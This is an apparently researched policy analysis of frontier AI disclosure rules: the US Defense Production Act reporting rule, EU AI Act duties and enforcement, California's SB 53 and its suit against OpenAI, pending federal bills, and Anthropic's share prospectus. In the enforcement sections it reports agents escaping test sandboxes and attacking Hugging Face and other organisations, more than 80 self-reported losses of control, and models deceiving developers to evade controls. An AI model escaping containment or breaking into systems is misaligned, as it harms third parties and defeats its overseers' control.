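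Congress had not passed a law requiring AI companies to report, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, describes the act as a Cold War–era law giving the president powers to ensure the nation's defence. It lets the government survey companies to find out whether American industry could support the military. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs these surveys, therefore justified the AI reports largely in terms of military supply. In its proposed rule, published in the Federal Register (2024), BIS said it needed the information partly to decide whether to stimulate the development of the kind of AI models covered by the reports, and a company that reported a dangerous capability would also have been describing it to a potential military customer.

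### The quarterly rule

BIS proposed the rule in September 2024. Every quarter, a company would email BIS about any training run above 10²⁶ operations or any large cluster it planned for the next six months. BIS would then send questions about the training, the security of the weights and the test results, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company with nothing more to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop filing.

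The notices would have let officials check a company's stated plans against what it later did. If a company said in April that it planned no large training runs and then began one in August, BIS could have asked whether its plans had changed or its notice had been false. A series of notices would also have shown how often each company's plans changed, which a single pledge cannot show.

Under the proposal, however, a company that decided on a training run in late April and finished it in June would not have had to report it until 15 July. The figures above suggest that a run could be that short. BIS could have closed this gap by requiring notice within a few days of any change of plan.

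The Defense Production Act forbids officials to publish what companies tell them in these surveys unless the president decides that keeping it secret would harm national defence. The Act also lets the government inspect a company's records and premises and take sworn testimony, so BIS had legal means to check the answers, although its proposal relied on written questions. BIS called the information extremely sensitive and asked the public how to collect and store it. A single file on every leading developer's plans, data centres and defences would be a valuable target for foreign spies, and a ban on publication would not stop them from stealing it.

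Before the rule was in place, BIS sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models, and it had received answers by September. In its Federal Register notice, BIS did not name the companies, give the number of replies or describe their contents. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the reporting thresholds, and said that all or virtually all models then in use fell below 10²⁶ operations. If so, the reports required under that threshold then would mostly have concerned models that did not yet exist.

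"Between zero and 15" is a strangely wide range for an agency that had surveyed the industry eight months earlier. BIS may have been protecting the companies' answers or may have learned little from them, and outsiders cannot tell which.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The proposed rule never took effect, and the AGORA database of AI laws still lists it as a proposal, under the title *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). A duty that rests on one president's order is easy for the next to remove, and secrecy probably made this one even easier to remove, because its defenders could not cite any danger the reports might have revealed.

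### What the EU asks for

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on the providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a tenth of the US threshold. The European Commission's list of systemic risks, quoted by Fortune (2026), includes chemical and biological incidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Obligations For GPAI Models Now Applicable*, providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers.

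Under Article 52, providers must also notify the Commission of such a model within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. A developer that has decided on a large training run may therefore have to give notice before the run is over. This is the closest EU equivalent to the American duty to report plans, but it covers much less, because the notice mainly establishes that the model falls in the regulated class.

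Most of the detail comes from the July 2025 code of practice. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) describes it as a voluntary tool, prepared by independent experts, that helps providers demonstrate compliance. Its Safety and Security chapter asks for two main documents. The first is a safety framework covering all of a company's models. It should include an estimate of when the company expects to build a model that exceeds the highest risk level its models have reached so far, which would be valuable information to a rival.

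The second document is a model report. According to BCLP, another law firm, signatories must give it to the AI Office before placing a model on the market, and it covers the risks they found, their analysis and their safeguards. The company must explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that explanation. It must update the report if it later has good reason to think the explanation no longer holds. Anthropic can change its own policy without notice, but under the code a regulator already has the company's account of which conditions should make it reconsider.

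| What the developer provides | What the AI Office receives | What the public receives |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of a model with systemic risk | The notice and supporting information | The model's name, if the Commission lists it |
| Safety framework | The full text | A summary, where publishing one helps to limit the risk |
| Model report | The full text | A summary on the same condition, without commercial secrets |
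| Serious incident report | A first report within days | Nothing, unless the company or the Commission chooses to speak |

The Commission's list of signatories includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). In July 2025 Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Both companies must still comply with the Act, and providers that reject the code must demonstrate compliance in some other way. A signature is therefore weak evidence of a developer's intentions, because a reckless company would also have to satisfy the Act and might find the code the most convenient way to do it.

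### The confidentiality rule

Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission and everyone else who applies the law to keep what they learn confidential. *Recital 167*, which explains the rule in the Act's preamble, mentions trade secrets, public and national security, and the integrity of criminal and administrative proceedings. An official therefore may not tell Google how OpenAI protects its weights, or announce which weaknesses a model report describes.

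A post on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that the article favours companies. Regulators must show that a disclosure is "strictly necessary", a phrase the Act does not define, while companies can invoke trade secrets with little evidence. According to the post, companies can often obstruct access just by asserting confidentiality.

The post seems too pessimistic about what the AI Office can obtain. It predates the Commission's enforcement powers, under which providers of these models must answer formal requests or risk a fine. Its argument is stronger when applied to what the public can learn. If a company marks a test result as a trade secret, the Commission has to justify revealing it, and an official who says nothing is much less likely to be sued than one who publishes it.

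### The Commission starts asking

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. In mid-July, an agent running on two OpenAI models had left its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. At the end of July, Anthropic revealed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) describes both incidents as the background to the Commission's requests for information from dozens of companies.

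In late August the Commission sent its first formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had received questions about security. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission asked how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations and how they monitor models after release. The Commission sent separate requests about copyright and training data to more than 30 companies.

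Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that companies risk fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, and that the AI Office can evaluate a model itself if the information it receives is not enough. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) puts the maximum fine for breaches such as inadequate safeguards at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. In extreme cases the Commission can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market.

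These powers can make a false report unprofitable. A developer with €20 billion in annual revenue faces a maximum fine of €600 million. Suppose that hiding a weakness would save it €60 million by avoiding a delayed release. By the rule of thumb from the first section, hiding the weakness stops being worthwhile once the chance of a maximum fine exceeds 10%. The penalty is large enough to deter most lies, provided the Commission has a reasonable chance of noticing them and is willing to impose a fine close to the maximum.

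At first the Commission would not name the recipients, but in October Virkkunen confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms. By then there was also a dispute over whether the Act applied to the summer's incidents. Euronews, in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), asked whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers contest its reach. Virkkunen maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle.

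The code gives her some support, since it treats evaluation as part of a model's entire life cycle. But the model report is due only when a model goes on the market, so a company that trains a model and uses it only internally may never have to write one. The US order, by contrast, applied to training whether or not a release followed. California has since addressed part of this problem by requiring developers to send its emergency office confidential summaries of the risks from internal use.

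On 6 November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. It asked how many incidents had occurred, which had affected Europe, which models were involved and how the companies had changed their practices. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor, and was still gathering information about incidents in late November.

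### Voluntary testing

Governments can also ask to test a model themselves. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 and kept it as the industry's main contact for voluntary testing. Britain's AISI also depends on developers' consent, because it has no legal power to demand a model. The drawback of relying on consent became clear when AISI could not properly test OpenAI's final fix for GPT-5.5.

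In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave voluntary access a more formal basis. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a process for companies to voluntarily disclose "covered frontier models" to the government before public release. According to Defense One (2026), the order encourages companies to provide access 30 days before release, down from 90 in an earlier outline, and forbids agencies to require a licence or prior clearance. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* reports that classified tests of cyber capabilities will help determine which models are covered. US policy has moved from compulsory reports on planned training to optional access to nearly finished models.

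Testing provides better evidence of capability than any report, because the tester does not have to take the developer's word, but it provides little evidence about plans. A government that receives a model 30 days before release learns that a launch is near, but learns nothing about the larger model that may already be in training. Thirty days is also a short time to find a serious problem and persuade a company to fix it when the company has no obligation to delay the release.

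The EU sought access to the newest models before its own powers began, so it depended on developers' goodwill. The Decoder reported that OpenAI was already in talks with the Commission, while cooperation with Anthropic was proving harder. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that Anthropic later offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to Mythos, whose capabilities had alarmed European politicians. In the same article, Virkkunen points out that from August companies would have to answer requests for information and, where necessary, provide access to their models.

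### Are companies more candid in private?

The argument for confidentiality is that a company will tell an official things it would not publish, such as a weakness in its safeguards or the date of its next training run. An official who receives such reports from every developer can also compare them and notice when one looks odd.

The summer's incidents offer some support for the argument. In a report carried by Euronext, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them about incidents before these became public. But both companies disclosed incidents publicly soon afterwards, so they may only have been giving the Commission early notice of what they were going to publish anyway. Only incidents that a company reports privately and never publishes would properly test the argument, and outsiders cannot count those.

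Virkkunen was less encouraging in Lisbon in November, when she said that the companies were reporting incidents but that the Commission lacked a full picture. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), the Commission had sometimes learned of incidents from the press. The fuller account in Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* includes her explanation that companies sometimes seem unaware of what their own agents are doing. If she is right, confidentiality can solve only part of the problem, because a candid company can still file a false report when it does not know what happened on its own machines.

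Someone therefore has to check the reports, but the AI Office has few people to do it. According to Pisonero Hernández, it employs more than 140 staff, of whom just over 40 work in the AI safety unit. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chairs who led the drafting of the safety chapter said they had assumed that about 5 to 15 providers would have to meet these duties. That is roughly three to eight safety staff per provider, fewer than a frontier developer can assign to a single model, and some of them must also write guidance, deal with incidents and run the office.

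The Commission also has the help of a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a confidential channel for whistleblowers, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The channel costs little but may be valuable, since an employee who knows that a report is false can save the AI Office months of searching. The Commission is building secure environments where it can test advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

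In an open letter summarised by Uuk, several civil society groups object that the most demanding duties under the current arrangements depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to develop the ability to verify claims about computing use and test results. This is a sensible priority, because a false claim about either could make the rest of a model report misleading.

However well staffed the Commission is, nobody outside it can tell whether its officials compared the August answers with a company's internal records or simply filed them. Without revealing anyone's secrets, the Commission could publish how many model reports arrived on time, how many it checked against original test data and how often it found mistakes. BIS published no such facts about its survey, so outsiders could not judge whether ending the reports made anyone less safe.

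Rivals also have trouble getting the evidence they need. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors depends on strong evidence about those competitors' safeguards. The AI Office may already hold much of that evidence, but Article 78 would probably stop it from showing Anthropic the reports. The office might be able to publish a general finding about the industry. But with perhaps five companies at the frontier, a statement that four have adequate safeguards would lead people to speculate about the fifth.

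## California's SB 53: public safety plans backed by penalties

In September 2025 California passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known as SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and to send the state some further information in confidence. According to the findings in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported enough to protect the public.

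Each company writes its own plan under the Act, which does not specify which tests to run or which result should stop a release. The state can penalise a company for breaking its plan or lying about it, whereas a company that broke its 2023 White House commitments risked only embarrassment.

### What developers must disclose

The Act defines a frontier developer as one that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or has begun training one and intends to use that much. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. A frontier developer is "large", and has many more duties, if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

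The Act focuses on catastrophic risks, which it defines as foreseeable risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model might give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user.

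| Disclosure | Who must make it | Who receives it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | The public | Yearly review, with material changes published within 30 days |
| Transparency report on a new model | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | The public | By the time of release |
| Summary of risk from internal use | Large developers | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses |
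| Report of a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | The Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |

The company must explain in its framework how it sets danger thresholds, chooses safeguards, uses outside assessors and protects unreleased model weights. It must also explain how it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house, and what would lead it to update the framework. If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act does not define that phrase. This rule would not have stopped Anthropic from loosening its security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4. Anthropic would have owed the public an explanation, but possibly not until after the release.

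The transparency report contains basic facts about a new model, such as its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and the results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer could apparently meet this last requirement by reporting that none were.

A company does not have to publish a transparency report on a model that only its own staff use. The EU's code of practice has the same gap. In California, the quarterly summaries sent to the Office of Emergency Services partly fill it, but the company writes them, and the Act gives the office no power to inspect the tests behind them.

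Developers must report only four kinds of critical safety incident. The first is harm from a catastrophic risk. The second and third are loss of control of a model and a breach of model weights, if either causes death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

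SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report one of the most serious AI incidents so far. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face. No injuries were reported, so OpenAI probably had to report the attack only if it met the law's conditions on deception, which is open to argument.

### Lies, broken plans and whistleblowers

SB 53 forbids a frontier developer to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead anyone about whether it is following its framework. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

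Penalizing false statements works better when they are about conduct than when they are about intentions. If a company says its staff tested a model for help with biological weapons, the attorney general can look for the test records. If it says it intends to pause at some threshold, the attorney general would have to prove that it never meant to, which is very hard. The duty to comply with the framework helps because the attorney general only has to compare what the company wrote with what it did.

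The duty to comply also gives a company's lawyers a reason to promise as little as possible. A court could enforce "we will not release the model until two outside experts approve the safeguards", but could hardly enforce "we will take outside views into account". A company can also publish more than one document. Anthropic, which had endorsed SB 53, published a compliance framework shortly before the law took effect, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The ban on misleading statements presumably applies to both documents, but the duty to comply may apply only to the one that serves as its framework under the Act.

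Employees are the most likely to notice a broken promise. SB 53 protects those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for reporting a violation, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable colleague. They need only reasonable cause to believe what they report.

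If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to each person who uses it, and share the reports with directors every quarter. An engineer without safety duties who discovers a false safety claim has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

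### The redaction rule

Developers can remove information from the documents they publish under the Act only where necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. In the published version, they must say what kind of information they removed and justify the removal, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. They must keep the full text for five years.

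A framework might, for example, explain how a company would detect an intruder copying its model weights, and list the servers it monitors. The company could remove the list on cybersecurity grounds, and would then add a note explaining that it had removed the names of monitored servers because an intruder could use them to avoid detection. Readers would know that the missing text was not, say, a weaker threshold for stopping a release. If the company wrote only "confidential information removed", readers would learn almost nothing, and the company would need a reason why even a general description was dangerous.

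The rule's weakness is that nobody is assigned to check whether a company's notes explaining its redactions are accurate. Anthropic's own policy at least requires an outside reviewer for some heavily redacted reports. Under SB 53, the company keeps the full text on file, and the attorney general can ask for it during an investigation. This gives the company some reason to be honest, since a false justification could be discovered up to five years later.

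A company can also avoid the redaction rule by leaving details out of its framework, because it does not have to describe, justify or keep details it never wrote down. In that respect, the Act is stricter with a developer that writes a full plan and redacts part of it than with one that writes a vague plan.

### What a million dollars deters

A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a required document, makes a forbidden statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. The amount depends on how serious the violation was, and only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. The law also forbids smaller frontier developers from misleading people about catastrophic risk, but the penalty clause does not mention them.

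The rule of thumb from the first section shows how little such a penalty can deter. Suppose that hiding a plan is worth $100 million to a developer and that the state has a one in two chance of finding out. For a single violation, the expected penalty is at most

½ × $1 million = $500,000

which is half of one per cent of the gain. For the expected penalty to equal the gain, the developer would have to commit 200 separate violations:

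½ × 200 × $1 million = $100 million

Even if the state were certain to find out, it would take 100 violations at the maximum penalty.

The Act does not say how to count violations, but one hidden plan seems unlikely to produce 200. If a company repeated the same lie in its framework, four quarterly summaries and three transparency reports, a court might count eight violations, making the expected penalty at most $4 million. The EU's maximum fines rise with a company's revenue and can be more than a hundred times larger.

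The penalty is better suited to enforcing the Act's cheaper duties. Publishing a transparency report on time costs a developer very little, and few would risk a lawsuit and a $1 million penalty to avoid it. The penalty is a weaker deterrent when keeping a promise means delaying a valuable model, which is when outsiders most need to know whether the company will keep it.

Damage to reputation could cost a company far more than the law's penalties. If a company worth $500 billion lost 0.1% of its value after a court found that it had lied, its owners would lose $500 million. A 50% chance of exposure would then be enough to deter the lie. But investors did not seem to mind when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. They may take a proven lie more seriously than an open change of policy, but relying on this would be unwise.

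The Act leaves existing legal remedies in place, so the attorney general can also use older and broader laws. An injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, could force a company to suspend a type of test until its safeguards improve, and the delay might cost more than any penalty in SB 53. A court can also order disgorgement, the surrender of profits from misconduct. Disgorgement grows with the gain, but it does not deter a lie by itself, because a developer with a one in two chance of losing its $100 million gain still expects to come out $50 million ahead.

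### The first year

SB 53 makes it much easier for outsiders to check whether a large developer has published what the law requires. The researchers who scored companies on the White House commitments often could not tell whether a company had not done the work or had just not published it. Under SB 53, a large developer that publishes no framework is breaking the law, and anyone can see that the framework is missing. Outsiders can also check whether a transparency report appeared by a model's release date and whether it explains its redactions.

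Outsiders cannot fully count the reports made in 2026, because SB 53 exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and whistleblowers' reports from California's public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised totals of the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblowers' reports. These totals may show whether the reporting channels are in use, but they will not show which companies used them or how many incidents went unreported.

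Outsiders also have trouble telling which companies the Act covers, because few people know how much computing power went into a model. The legislature seems to have foreseen this problem, since it told the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and consider, among other things, whether outsiders could verify who falls under them.

### California sues OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September 2026 and subpoenaed OpenAI around the end of that month. The California Attorney General's Office, in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), said it was also monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California law. On 16 November Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. Mint's *Trouble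 mounts for OpenAI* describes this as the first suit by a state specifically over the cyberattacks. Atkins (2026), in *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, reported that a public interest law nonprofit had brought its own case in September.

The caption of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites only the Unfair Competition Law, which begins at section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code and bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which concerns public nuisances. Although the caption does not cite SB 53, that law could still play a part in the case because an "unlawful" practice can be a breach of some other law. The state does not need SB 53, however, to sue a company for misleading the public.

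According to the state's complaint, OpenAI repeatedly assured users and the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in sandboxes, sealed environments strong enough to stop them escaping. But the state alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models during experiments, failed to follow its internal policies, and ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had already escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days after it happened. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta calls the company's promises about safety and security deceptive.

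For its nuisance claim against OpenAI, California must show harm to a community or a considerable number of people, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value. If the court agreed, a developer could be liable for dangerous tests even if it had described them honestly.

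The complaint also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. It says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give detailed information about all of these incidents. It also says the company responded to the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports the attorney general's view that the full scale of the problem is unknown because OpenAI has not answered his questions.

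OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told CBS News that the suit seemed to target OpenAI alone for a problem that all the leading AI labs had found (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He said the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the problem and would keep working constructively with Bonta's office. He also told the Associated Press that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

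Pusateri has a point about the industry, since Anthropic's models also broke into other organisations' systems. That may help OpenAI argue that its testing was not unusually careless, but it does not rebut the charge that OpenAI misdescribed its own testing. Records can show whether a statement that the company watched its experiments constantly is true, regardless of what happened at other laboratories.

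OpenAI supplied the figure that Bonta used when his public statement called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK cautions that these were self-reported losses of control, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. If companies see their admissions used in court and turned into headlines, they may admit less. But if a company could give the state a total and refuse the details without consequence, it would also have little reason to give the details. By suing, the state makes withholding them riskier, and if the case proceeds, it can use the court's powers to demand internal records.

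Bonta wants the court to order changes in OpenAI's practices, make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each of the two defendants, or $5,000 in total. If the chance of exposure is again one in two, the state would have to prove 40,000 violations for the expected penalty to match the $100 million gain in the earlier example. That might be easier than proving 200 under SB 53 if the court counted every customer whom a misleading statement reached, but it might instead count each statement once.

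As of late November, no court had ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law. Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* reported only that Bonta had repeated his accusations in his weekly newsletter.

### Other states and Congress

SB 53's biggest omission is that it doesn't require outside audits. Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits from 2028, and California added two laws on auditors in 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405. Audits would make violations more likely to be detected, which matters more than a framework's wording when a company is deciding whether to break it. New York's own frontier safety law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027, after which a false statement could get a company into legal trouble in both California and New York.

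Congress may pre-empt, or override, much of this. In 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Department of Justice to create a task force to challenge such laws (Lennett, 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*). The order could not create a national standard, so Trump used it to ask Congress to pass one. In March 2026 the White House published a framework calling on Congress to pre-empt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens".

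Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill in June. For three years, it would stop states from regulating how developers build AI models. It would also set stricter federal rules than SB 53. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), large developers would have to hire licensed independent auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems. Penalties would run to $1 million per violation per day. In the earlier example, the expected penalty for a single violation would match the $100 million gain after 200 days.

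Supporters of the federal bill say AI companies need one national standard. In MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*, the Republican Erin Houchin warns that a patchwork of fifty state laws could put the United States behind China. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, replies that states have acted as a backstop while Congress has stalled. The disagreement is partly about timing. If the federal rules worked from the first day, they would probably deter more dishonesty than SB 53 does, but a freeze on state laws could begin before there were any licensed auditors to hire.

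The draft was later split into separate bills. The safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act, which was introduced on 23 July and which *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) identifies as H.R. 9925. It would require frontier developers to publish information about their models, write plans for managing severe risks, report incidents and submit to review by independent verification organisations. As of mid-September, the bill was waiting in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December.

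Trahan's office told Saxena that the proposal would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. SB 53 already does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. But the draft would not pre-empt general consumer protection laws, and Bonta's main claim relies on one. If Congress passed the draft's pre-emption clause, California could lose its power to make developers publish safety plans but could still sue them for misleading people about safety.

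## Anthropic's share prospectus: plans disclosed under securities law

Federal securities law also penalises companies for misleading statements, and it lets investors sue for their losses without waiting for a regulator to act. A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), usually on Form S-1. The main part of the form, the prospectus, sets out the company's business, finances, plans and risks.

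Anthropic sent the SEC a confidential draft on 1 June 2026, made its filing public on 26 October and amended it on 2 and 10 November. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. It sold about 980 million shares at $83 each, some on behalf of existing shareholders. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the sale raised a total of $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June.

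### What Anthropic told investors

The filing is most precise about computing power. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that by 2 November Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, almost all for computing and infrastructure. Reuters had earlier counted at least $518 billion of commitments over ten years, according to 24 Chasa's *Anthropic подаде документи за излизане на борсата* (2026). About 80% of these either could not be cancelled or required Anthropic to pay whether or not it used the capacity.

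No company would sign such contracts just to mislead its rivals, so they are strong evidence that Anthropic plans to keep growing. They are weaker evidence of how it will use the computers, because a company that paused training could still serve customers with them.

Anthropic seems to have been more open with investors than with the public about automating AI research. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gave "20XX?" as the date when Claude might build its own successors, and stressed that this was not inevitable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as making this the core of the business plan, and reports Anthropic's claim that it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. On this reading, the prospectus sets as a goal what the June essay described as a trend that society should prepare for, though the two documents don't strictly contradict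 each other.

Anthropic made its strongest statements about slowing down outside the prospectus. Amodei urged the whole industry to slow down in a September essay, arguing that even an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger (quoted in Moran 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic says in the prospectus that it will admit outside evaluators unilaterally but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does.

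On the day of the listing, Amodei dropped that condition. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes his message that Anthropic "will pace the training and deployment of AI systems", taking as long as it needs to be confident that they are safe. He called this commitment unequivocal and said the company would not bend to business or political pressure. For a rival deciding which version to believe, it matters that the conditional one appeared in the prospectus, where a false statement is much more dangerous for the company.

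### What a false statement could cost

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue if a registration statement, when it took effect, contained an untrue statement of a material fact or omitted one needed to keep it from being misleading. Investors do not have to prove intent to deceive, and the company can be liable even for an honest mistake. Its directors, the executives who signed the statement and the banks that underwrote the offering are also liable unless they can show that they had reasonable grounds, usually after an investigation, to believe the statement was accurate and complete. Anthropic's 22 underwriters therefore had their own reason to question what the company told them.

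Section 11 does not cover Amodei's message because it was not part of the registration statement. Investors who sued over the message would probably have to use the SEC's general anti-fraud rule and prove that he knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

Damages under Section 11 depend on how far the shares fall below the offering price. An investor who paid $83 and sues when the shares are worth $73 can claim $10, unless the company proves that something other than the false statement caused the loss. Across 980 million shares that comes to $9.8 billion. In the earlier example, a developer gained $100 million by hiding a plan. If exposure would cost it $9.8 billion, the lie stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught exceeds

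$100 million / $9.8 billion ≈ 1%

Under SB 53, by contrast, even certain exposure would not deter the same lie.

This calculation somewhat overstates the strength of Section 11. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50, and the law ignores losses above the offering price, so the shares could fall by about a quarter from there before anyone had a claim. Investors must also show that their shares came from the registered offering, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Slack v. Pirani* (2023). That may be hard for people who bought on the open market, where those shares could be mixed with shares sold by employees. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day. Nobody can sue under Section 11 more than three years after the offering, and many of Anthropic's plans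 extend well beyond that.

### Statements about the future

The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 created a safe harbour for forward-looking statements by listed companies. Investors generally cannot sue over a forecast if the company attached meaningful warnings to it, or if they cannot prove that the speaker knew it was false. Congress excluded initial public offerings from the safe harbour, so Anthropic could not rely on it for the plans in its prospectus.

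The exclusion still leaves companies some protection. Judges had already developed a similar doctrine, under which specific warnings can stop a forecast from being misleading, and it still applies to initial offerings. The Supreme Court also held in *Omnicare* (2015) that a sincere opinion in a registration statement is not false merely because it turns out to be wrong. The opinion can still mislead if the company leaves out important facts about the basis for it. So Anthropic could be liable for saying it expected its research to speed up if it did not, or if it hid evidence that seriously undermined that expectation.

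More importantly, Section 11 makes a company liable for misdescribing its plan, but not for changing it later. If Anthropic truthfully told investors in November that it intended to slow down under certain conditions, and changed its mind in March, its November statement would still have been true. As a listed company, Anthropic must report material changes in its risks every quarter, which gives outsiders regular evidence of whether its plans have changed. But the safe harbour generally covers the forecasts in those reports.

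### One paragraph, three versions

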